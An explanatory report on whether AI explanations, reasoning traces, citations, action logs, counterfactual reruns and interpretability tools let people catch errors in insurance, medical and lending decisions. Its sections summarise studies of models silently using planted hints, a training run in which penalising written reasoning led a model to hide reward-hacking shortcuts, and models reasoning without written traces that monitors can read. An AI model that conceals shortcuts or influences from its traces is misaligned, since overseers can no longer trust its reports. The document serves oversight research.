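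Researchers often test completeness by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a suggested answer added. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, the suggestion comes from a user who claims to be unsure. A case counts as silent use of the hint if the model was wrong without the hint, gave the hinted answer with it, and produced a trace containing no phrase such as "hint", "suggested answer" or "the user". The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change, although a model's answers can also vary by chance between runs.

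According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models frequently based an answer on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the same problem in 2025. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that they used six kinds of hint. Providers have since replaced the models in both studies, but newer models still use hints without mentioning them.

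### When the hint is in a file

The insurer's agent found the phone note by opening a file, but most of these tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user thinks. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as file search. All 15 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest has 1.6 trillion parameters.

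Gema and colleagues also used a stricter test. A trace can mention the user's opinion once, argue for that opinion throughout and still pass the usual check, although it never records a decision to go along with the user. They therefore looked for a stated intention to tailor the answer. Their main measure is:

undisclosed share = share of answers that follow the user's view × (1 − share of those whose traces disclose the decision)

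For example, suppose half the answers follow the user's view and 60% of their traces disclose this. The undisclosed share is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers. If only 20% of the traces disclose it, the share doubles to 40%, although the answers are no more biased. Gema and colleagues included only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, to avoid counting opinions it would have expressed anyway.

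All 15 models disclosed the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when it was raw material than when it was a summary. For raw material and summaries combined, the drop from the user's message to a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A typed phone note in a claim file is raw material that reaches the agent through a tool, which is the combination with the least disclosure.

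Better instructions did not reliably fix this. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in undisclosed answers by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but Qwen 3.5's gap narrowed mostly because its disclosure got worse when the evidence was in the user's message.

The exact levels of disclosure are less certain than the comparisons. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each trace disclosed the decision. A second judge found more disclosure for every model but confirmed the main findings. The evidence also concerned users' preferences rather than facts about claimants, so an insurer would have to plant phone notes in its own test files to learn how often its agent uses them without disclosing it.

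### Penalising what a model writes

Training the agent not to write about irrelevant things, such as a caller's manner, may not solve the insurer's problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning.

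The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. Someone who only counted suspicious words in the traces would therefore have reported a large improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to about 459.

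In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty is what stopped the model discussing them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other training. But Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The insurer should likewise penalise bad decisions, not the content of the traces. It should also ask its provider whether anyone has trained the model on the content of its reasoning, because a model trained that way may leave shortcuts out of its traces while still taking them.

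### When a trace is useful evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that traces are still well worth using. Every known method of overseeing AI misses some misbehaviour, and the paper recommends reading traces alongside other safety methods, while warning that the chance to monitor models this way may be easily lost. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already provided some supporting evidence in March 2025. It reported that GPT-4o could detect shortcuts in a coding agent's work by reading the agent's reasoning, and that this can be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. GPT-4o was weaker than the o3-mini model it was checking, so the model reading a trace need not be as capable as the one that wrote it.

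The hint tests may also make traces look less faithful than they are. A model can adopt a suggested answer without working through the problem, so it has no need to write about the suggestion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Research described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* found that answers depended more on the trace when the problem required more computation and when the model had been trained for reasoning. A large model without that training was more likely to answer without relying on its trace.

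Models need to write out their reasoning less and less, which is a problem if that need is what keeps the written reasoning faithful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, including this need. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything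 down.

Insurance claims differ from maths problems, but a claims handler could probably compare clause 7 with one letter in a few minutes, and a current model may be able to do that without any written working. If so, its trace is closer to a rationale. The model is more likely to need the trace for a claim with 60 documents and conflicting medical opinions.

The manager can therefore rely more on what a trace contains than on what it omits. A trace that includes "the caller sounded evasive, so this claim is doubtful" gives her a good reason to investigate, but the note could still have decided the matter even if the trace never mentions the call. Gema and colleagues found the same limitation when they asked two language models to detect answers that followed the user's view. Access to the trace helped the older model, GPT-4o-mini, regardless of where the evidence had appeared, but clearly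 helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the evidence had been in the user's message.

### Citations

The agent's email cites clause 7 and the doctor's letter, and the manager can open both. Clause 7 excludes conditions treated in the two years before the policy began. According to the letter, the worker was last treated three years before the policy began. Both documents are real and the agent quoted them correctly, but they do not support the rejection. The manager can overturn it without knowing how the model works, so citations are the most practical of the five records for catching this kind of mistake.

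If the treatment had been one year before the policy began, the citation would support the rejection, but the manager still wouldn't know whether the cited clause was the reason for it. The agent might have rejected the claim because of the phone note and then found a clause to justify the rejection. This matters if the agent approves similar claims from people whose files contain no such note.

Models can also depart from a document they are given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured this by giving models tasks that required them to stick to a source, including "opposing sources", and classifying the reasoning they wrote. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its traces classified as faithful. In 65.1% of its traces, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then produced an output that departed from it. On safety and social topics, the figure was 96.7%. GPT-4o's most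 common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from the document without saying so.

These percentages come from sources chosen to provoke a conflict, so they are not error rates for ordinary citations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also both date from 2024. But the results show why a trace that sounds responsible can be misleading. If the insurer's agent decides that the doctor's letter is unreliable and sets it aside, the reasoning may look careful to anyone who doesn't know that the agent was told to take the letter as written when applying the policy. Encouragingly, when a model explicitly reasoned that it should follow the source, it almost always did.

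An insurer can estimate the accuracy of its citations by sampling. If its staff check 300 randomly chosen citations and every one supports the statement it is attached to, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its citations fail, by the same calculation the bank's validators used for their 1,000 applications. With 60,000 citations a year, that still allows up to about 600 failures. The check also doesn't show whether the cited documents influenced the decisions.

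### Action logs

The software that runs the agent's tools can record each action as it happens, so the log doesn't depend on the model's own account. If the agent claims to have read the whole file but the log contains no request for the second page of the doctor's letter, the manager knows the claim is false. The log also shows that the agent opened the phone notes, which its email didn't mention. After an incident like Cursor's deletion of the company database, a log of the commands would be much better evidence of what happened than the agent's apology.

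The agent also opened the policy and the doctor's letter, so a record of opened files doesn't show which ones it relied on. Dykstra lists logs that capture events without context among the gaps that attackers have long exploited. For an agent, the missing context includes how it classified the situation, what it assumed and whose authority it was using. Dykstra also notes that a colleague who signs off a change can be questioned and sanctioned, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. A log entry reading "claim rejected by agent" therefore needs to include the name of the person responsible for the agent and the limits on what the agent was permitted to do.

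A more useful log would let the manager rerun the decision. It would have to include the exact model version, its settings, the insurer's standing instructions and the documents as they were that day. If someone has since corrected the phone note, rerunning the claim with the current file tests a different case.

### Running the claim again without the note

With such a log, the manager can remove the phone note, leave everything else the same and see whether the agent still rejects the claim. The model's answers vary, so each version needs several runs. If the agent rejects the claim in 25 of 30 runs with the note and in 4 of 30 without it, that is strong evidence that the note affects the decision, whatever the trace contains.

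Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts and has a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

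The organisation's own instructions can also be the cause. CHIVE found a model that had invented a file name for a tool. The system prompt, the standing text an organisation puts before every conversation, required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An insurer that orders its agent to return only "approve" or "reject" could similarly prevent it from reporting a missing medical letter.

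An investigation costs about $1 to $2 and requires only sending prompts and reading responses, which any deployer can do. That would be too expensive for every routine claim but very little for a disputed one. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effect of each edit, but not the written explanation that the investigator builds from those effects, which may be partly wrong or miss an important cause. For example, deleting the phone note also removes the fact that this was the worker's third claim, so the manager would need another version that keeps that fact and drops "sounded evasive".

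She could also ask the agent whether it would decide differently without the note. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of earlier experiments to train models to answer such questions about their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. But the researchers note that anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need to ask the model.

### Inspecting a model's internals

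As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Reading them could show influences that the model's written reasoning leaves out. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which Anthropic traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku affected one another. In some cases the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The researchers could see this in a diagram of the model's internal features, but not in its written reasoning.

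The simplest method is a probe, a small statistical model that learns to distinguish two situations using the activations. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* compresses the activations at the end of a trace to 50 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. To train a probe, researchers need examples labelled by whether the reasoning was genuine, which they can create by giving the model the answer in advance. The insurer has no such labels for its real claims.

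Other tools produce descriptions that people can read. Karvonen and colleagues tested three:

- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at a chosen word, each with a label.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It used either the conversation alone or up to five queries to one of the tools as well. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models under study. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

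The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. For the rejected claim, such a tool might report "suspicion about caller" and "rejecting claim" without showing that one led to the other. Similar tools have helped in audits of models that researchers had trained to hide an unusual behaviour. They may therefore be more useful to an insurer for checking a newly acquired model for hidden behaviours than for investigating a single claim.

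All these methods require access to the model's activations, and some also require its weights. A deployer can have both with an open-weight model. Gemma-3-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one large server chip, so an insurer with a capable technical team could run these tools on it. The largest model that Gema and colleagues tested would take up 1.6 terabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would require a cluster of chips. A deployer that rents a closed model normally receives only text. Anthropic could trace the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. An insurer using a closed Claude model would have to ask Anthropic to inspect it and then trust the answer, or run the claim again without the note.

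## Do explanations help people catch the system's errors?

Often the only check on an AI system's output is a doctor or loan officer who reads it, perhaps with an explanation, and decides whether to follow it. Overreliance means following an output that is wrong. Explanations should reduce overreliance, because people should be less likely to follow an output when they can see that the reasons for it are bad.

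Experiments can test whether explanations help people catch errors, but they have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly on their own and 78% with an AI system that explains its advice. The advice alone might account for all 8 points, so researchers need a group that gets the same advice without the explanation. They also have to look separately at the cases where the system is wrong. If the system is usually right, an explanation could raise average accuracy just by persuading people to follow the advice more often.

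### Heatmaps for a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

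Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps added 1.5 points to the small benefit of the standard model. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better (before rounding) than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have helped, but even a 7.2-point gain would have made up less than two thirds of the accuracy clinicians lost because of the biased model.

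University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps contained evidence of this bias, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a lung disease. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To catch this error, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what the model relied on, wonder why a lung diagnosis would depend on bones, and disregard the prediction. Radiologists, who regularly read X-rays, might have done this more often than the general hospital staff in the experiment.

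### Two studies of skin cancer

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not which features the model detected there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that also names these features and outlines them on the image. It uses features that dermatologists look for themselves, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation.

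The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a person diagnoses correctly. Seeing the system's diagnosis raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the explanation increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by almost 18%. They trusted the system just as much when it indicated uncertainty.

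On images that the system got wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. Not all of this agreement is overreliance, because some clinicians would have made the same mistakes alone. The increase may also be due to chance. But these figures provide no evidence that the explanations helped anyone notice an error.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each with the system's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same images again with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The researchers had improved the system since the earlier study and now showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, which may have made the explanations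 easier to use. Still, a 2.8-point gain on 16 images is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

The gain may also have come from seeing the images twice, because no group saw them a second time without explanations. The researchers cite radiology studies to argue that doctors rarely remember individual images. But the dermatologists could also have done better in the second round because they were warmed up or took more care, and the researchers accept that differences in care could have affected the results. Among the 25 dermatologists they tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which is not statistically significant in such a small group.

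The wider evidence also suggests the type of explanation matters. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Feature attributions, including heatmaps, more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, while their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, better decisions were associated with explanations that used similar past cases or named medical concepts, as the skin cancer system does. Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence "methodologically fragile" and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

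### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A diagnosis explained in prose may be easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested prose explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from short descriptions and scans, giving 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

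| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors' accuracy compared with no AI | Correct advice that doctors followed | Wrong advice that doctors followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

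The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. When its step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, the explanation was always wrong too, so that case has only one figure.

Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw plain output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct GPT-4's errors. That may be true compared with the ranked list, but the last column shows that doctors followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with plain output. But the 30.4% figure comes from only 23 doctors and four patients, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

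More accurate advice may explain much of the 7.2 points. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 15 when it gave plain output. A doctor who would otherwise have misdiagnosed that extra patient could gain 5 points just by following the advice. The step-by-step group also followed correct advice slightly more often.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were correct or all three were wrong. For these patients, doctors who saw the reasoning were right 94.0% of the time, and those who saw the ranked list 95.8%. The paper gives two conflicting figures for plain output, 89.6% and 77.6%, so it is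 unclear how large the remaining gap was.

The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the patients for whom AI support made the most difference. This is reasonable, but for those patients one format gave better advice than another, and the comparison was meant to remove that advantage. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that doctors do better with step-by-step output from GPT-4, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning is what helps them.

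The result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. However, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong for seven patients, compared with five for plain output and four for step-by-step reasoning, so the figures for wrong advice come from different sets of patients. The doctors rated all the formats as similarly helpful, so a hospital that used a satisfaction survey to choose between them would probably have missed these differences.

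### Loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to the work of the fictional bank's loan officer. In it, 306 online participants assessed ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. For each application, participants made their own decision, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then revise their decision. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, through one of four interfaces: a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, a similar chat built around the reasons they had given for their own decision, or a free-form conversation with GPT-4.

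| | Advice only | Dashboard | Fixed chat | Chat about own reasons | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

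The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The gains from following more good advice and the losses from following more bad advice largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence is stronger for the increase in following bad advice, because all four groups with explanations were significantly worse at keeping a right answer, while only the group with the fixed chat was significantly better at abandoning a wrong one.

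The free chat did the most harm, although it was the most natural way to ask questions. Its users also had the least accurate idea of which facts most affected the model's output. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. A fluent answer from GPT-4 may strengthen it.

The participants were not loan officers, and experience may change the effect of explanations, but the evidence on how is inconsistent. In the 2024 skin cancer study, the most experienced clinicians gained more from explanations, while those who rarely examined moles with a magnifying instrument became less accurate. The 2025 study found no link with years of experience. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), junior clinicians chose insulin doses more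 accurately with an explained AI system, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident, so the senior clinicians' confidence again rose without much gain in accuracy.

### Why people don't check

An explanation can expose an error only if somebody reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 online participants to predict which university students would drop out, before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation. For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it.

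The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. The AI had also agreed with everyone's first answer for that student, which gave participants little reason to read on. In general, they spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. The dermatologists in the 2025 study behaved similarly. When they saw only the system's diagnosis, their eyes stopped at about 14 points on the screen if they agreed with it and about 20 if they disagreed. Reviewers are therefore least likely to examine the system's errors when they have made the same ones themselves.

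Skimming the explanations did not seem to hurt the participants' accuracy, which rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards. People who decided within two seconds were right at least as often as people who took longer. If a system is usually right, following it without reading the explanation works well on average, but it fails when the system is wrong, and those are the cases the organisation wanted a human reviewer to catch.

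In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe overreliance partly as a matter of effort. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so they are more careful with an email to their boss than with judging the mood of a tweet. On this view, explanations should reduce overreliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task themselves.

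Suppose 5% of a bank's loan refusals are mistakes, and a loan officer spots half of the mistakes among the refusals she checks. On average, she has to check 40 refusals to find one mistake. If each check is a 20-minute reassessment of the whole application, she spends more than 13 hours per mistake found. Suppose also that half of the mistakes come from late payments that belong to someone else, and the explanation shows her which payments raised the applicant's risk score. If she can catch all of these mistakes by comparing the payments with the applicant's records, and this takes one minute per refusal, she spends 40 minutes per mistake found. She is much more likely to keep doing these shorter checks, although she will miss all other mistakes.

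A citation to a clause in an insurance policy has the same advantage, but a heatmap usually does not. To find out whether the highlighted patch is a tumour, a radiologist has to read the scan, which was the original task. A heatmap over the bones is an exception, since a radiologist can see at once that it covers the wrong part of the body, but that kind of error may be rare.

Changing how people work may help more than adding an explanation. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, feature attributions and explanations by example had no clear effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately. Getting a second opinion helped, and so did methods that force people to think, such as having them decide before they see the AI's advice. But Spillner and colleagues note that people in an earlier experiment liked such methods less. Deciding first was also not enough in the loan experiment,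 where everyone did so and those with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Most of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the outcome, since 20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers.

### When the explanation is wrong

The heatmaps over the bones fairly represented how a bad model worked, but a system can also give good advice and a faulty explanation for it. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 reached some correct diagnoses through faulty step-by-step reasoning. Doctors followed 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% of the correct diagnoses with correct reasoning. They may have overlooked the faults or recognised the right diagnosis regardless of the reasoning. Patients were no worse off either way, but the result suggests that the doctors were not using the reasoning to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

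In the other two formats, doctors were less likely to follow a correct diagnosis if the explanation was wrong. With the ranked list, they followed 87.7% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was also correct and 75.0% when it was wrong, so faulty explanations may have led them to reject some correct diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, a faulty explanation seems to have made doctors more likely to follow it. They followed 80.0% of wrong diagnoses with faulty explanations and 63.3% of those with correct ones. These comparisons involve different patients, some of whom may have been harder to diagnose. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that, overall, whether the explanation was correct mattered less than whether the diagnosis was correct.

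An explanation can also be wrong without looking wrong. Martens and colleagues note that sampled SHAP values can list different inputs as important from one run to the next. A loan officer normally sees only one run. If that run gives "late payments" as the main reason, checking the applicant's payment history won't reveal that another run might have given "size of the loan". Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an "illusion of accountability", where a reason is on file but nobody has properly examined why the system decided as it did.

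### Learning from results

Reviewers might learn to distrust a bad system by seeing how its cases turn out, even without explanations. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

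The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%.

Physicians who followed the labels saw distorted evidence. With 30 patients in each group, a typical physician would have seen about 19 recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. To discover the error, physicians had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

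A bank has even less chance to learn from experience, since it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its loan officers may therefore come to believe that the model is good at spotting bad borrowers, whether or not it is.

### What a human reviewer adds

Executives at the Bank of England and an international regulatory body consider having a person review each output an inadequate safeguard for generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Risk.net). They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use it. In *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (Insurance Journal, May 2026), Alain Otaegui of the European Banking Authority thinks that banks could already fully automate customer identity checks, but should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop".

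These positions are compatible. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system run by itself and steps in when something goes wrong. Neither the executives nor Otaegui relies on a reviewer to catch every wrong output.

The experiments support their doubts. In the radiology study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help. Reviewers can reject good advice as well as bad, and this matters more as systems improve. Suppose a system is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and doctors treat its advice as they treated GPT-4's step-by-step output. They would reject about 35 of the 50 wrong diagnoses, and might not always find the right one. They would also reject 57 to 87 of the correct ones, so their review would do more harm than good. Doctors might learn to defer to such an accurate system,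 but then they would probably catch fewer of its errors.

Human reviewers can still be useful despite these figures, because the experiments left out some of what reviewers know in practice. Participants in the loan study had only the 11 facts on the application, and the dermatologists had no patient histories. A real loan officer can phone the applicant and learn that a late payment belongs to somebody else, which the model can't find out. Organisations may therefore get more from reviewers who look for missing or wrong information than from those who second-guess the model's calculation.

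An organisation can also measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. Suppose the bank plants 100 wrong scores among its loan officers' normal work, stops any resulting letters from going out, and finds that the officers catch 60. It can then be 95% confident that they catch roughly 50% to 70% of errors like the ones it planted. If the bank shows explanations to only a random half of the officers, it will also learn whether the explanations help, although it would need more than 100 planted errors to detect a small difference.

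## Can a person use an explanation to challenge a decision?

The rejected loan applicant knows things that her file doesn't show, such as which of the late payments are really hers. To challenge the refusal with that knowledge, she has to find out what the bank relied on, and somebody at the bank has to consider her reply. Suppose her refusal letter includes the counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved if she had earned €3,000 more a year, or €2,850 a month instead of €2,600.

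She might read the letter to understand the decision, to find out how to get a loan next time, or to show that the bank should have approved her this time. It helps most with getting a loan next time, which researchers call recourse. If her pay rises by €250 a month and her other inputs and the model stay the same, she will get the loan. Showing that the decision was wrong is called contesting it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes the decision is correct, while contesting it starts from the suspicion that it is not. The letter shows the income at which the model would have approved her, but not whether the model was right to refuse her below that income.

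The letter could still expose a mistake by luck. If she already earns €2,850, she will realise that the bank has the wrong figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes a similar case, in which a lender has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant. An explanation reveals that error only if it mentions the ratio, whereas showing the applicant the file would always reveal it.

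### What European law gives her

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. When a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", have a person look at the case, give their own view and contest the decision.

In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter a contract. SCHUFA was a credit agency scoring people for other firms, so the ruling does not settle whether the same applies to a bank that runs its own model. The bank might argue that a loan officer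 made the decision, but that argument would be weak if the officer almost always followed the score.

A later case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), clarified what the person must be told. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and the agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. The agency lost in 2019 but disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had done enough. CK had learned only that certain facts about her had "equal weighting" and that her score indicated very good credit.

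CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information the agency must disclose under EU law.

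In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency cannot use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. Sending her the formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency also has to explain why the favourable score it sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

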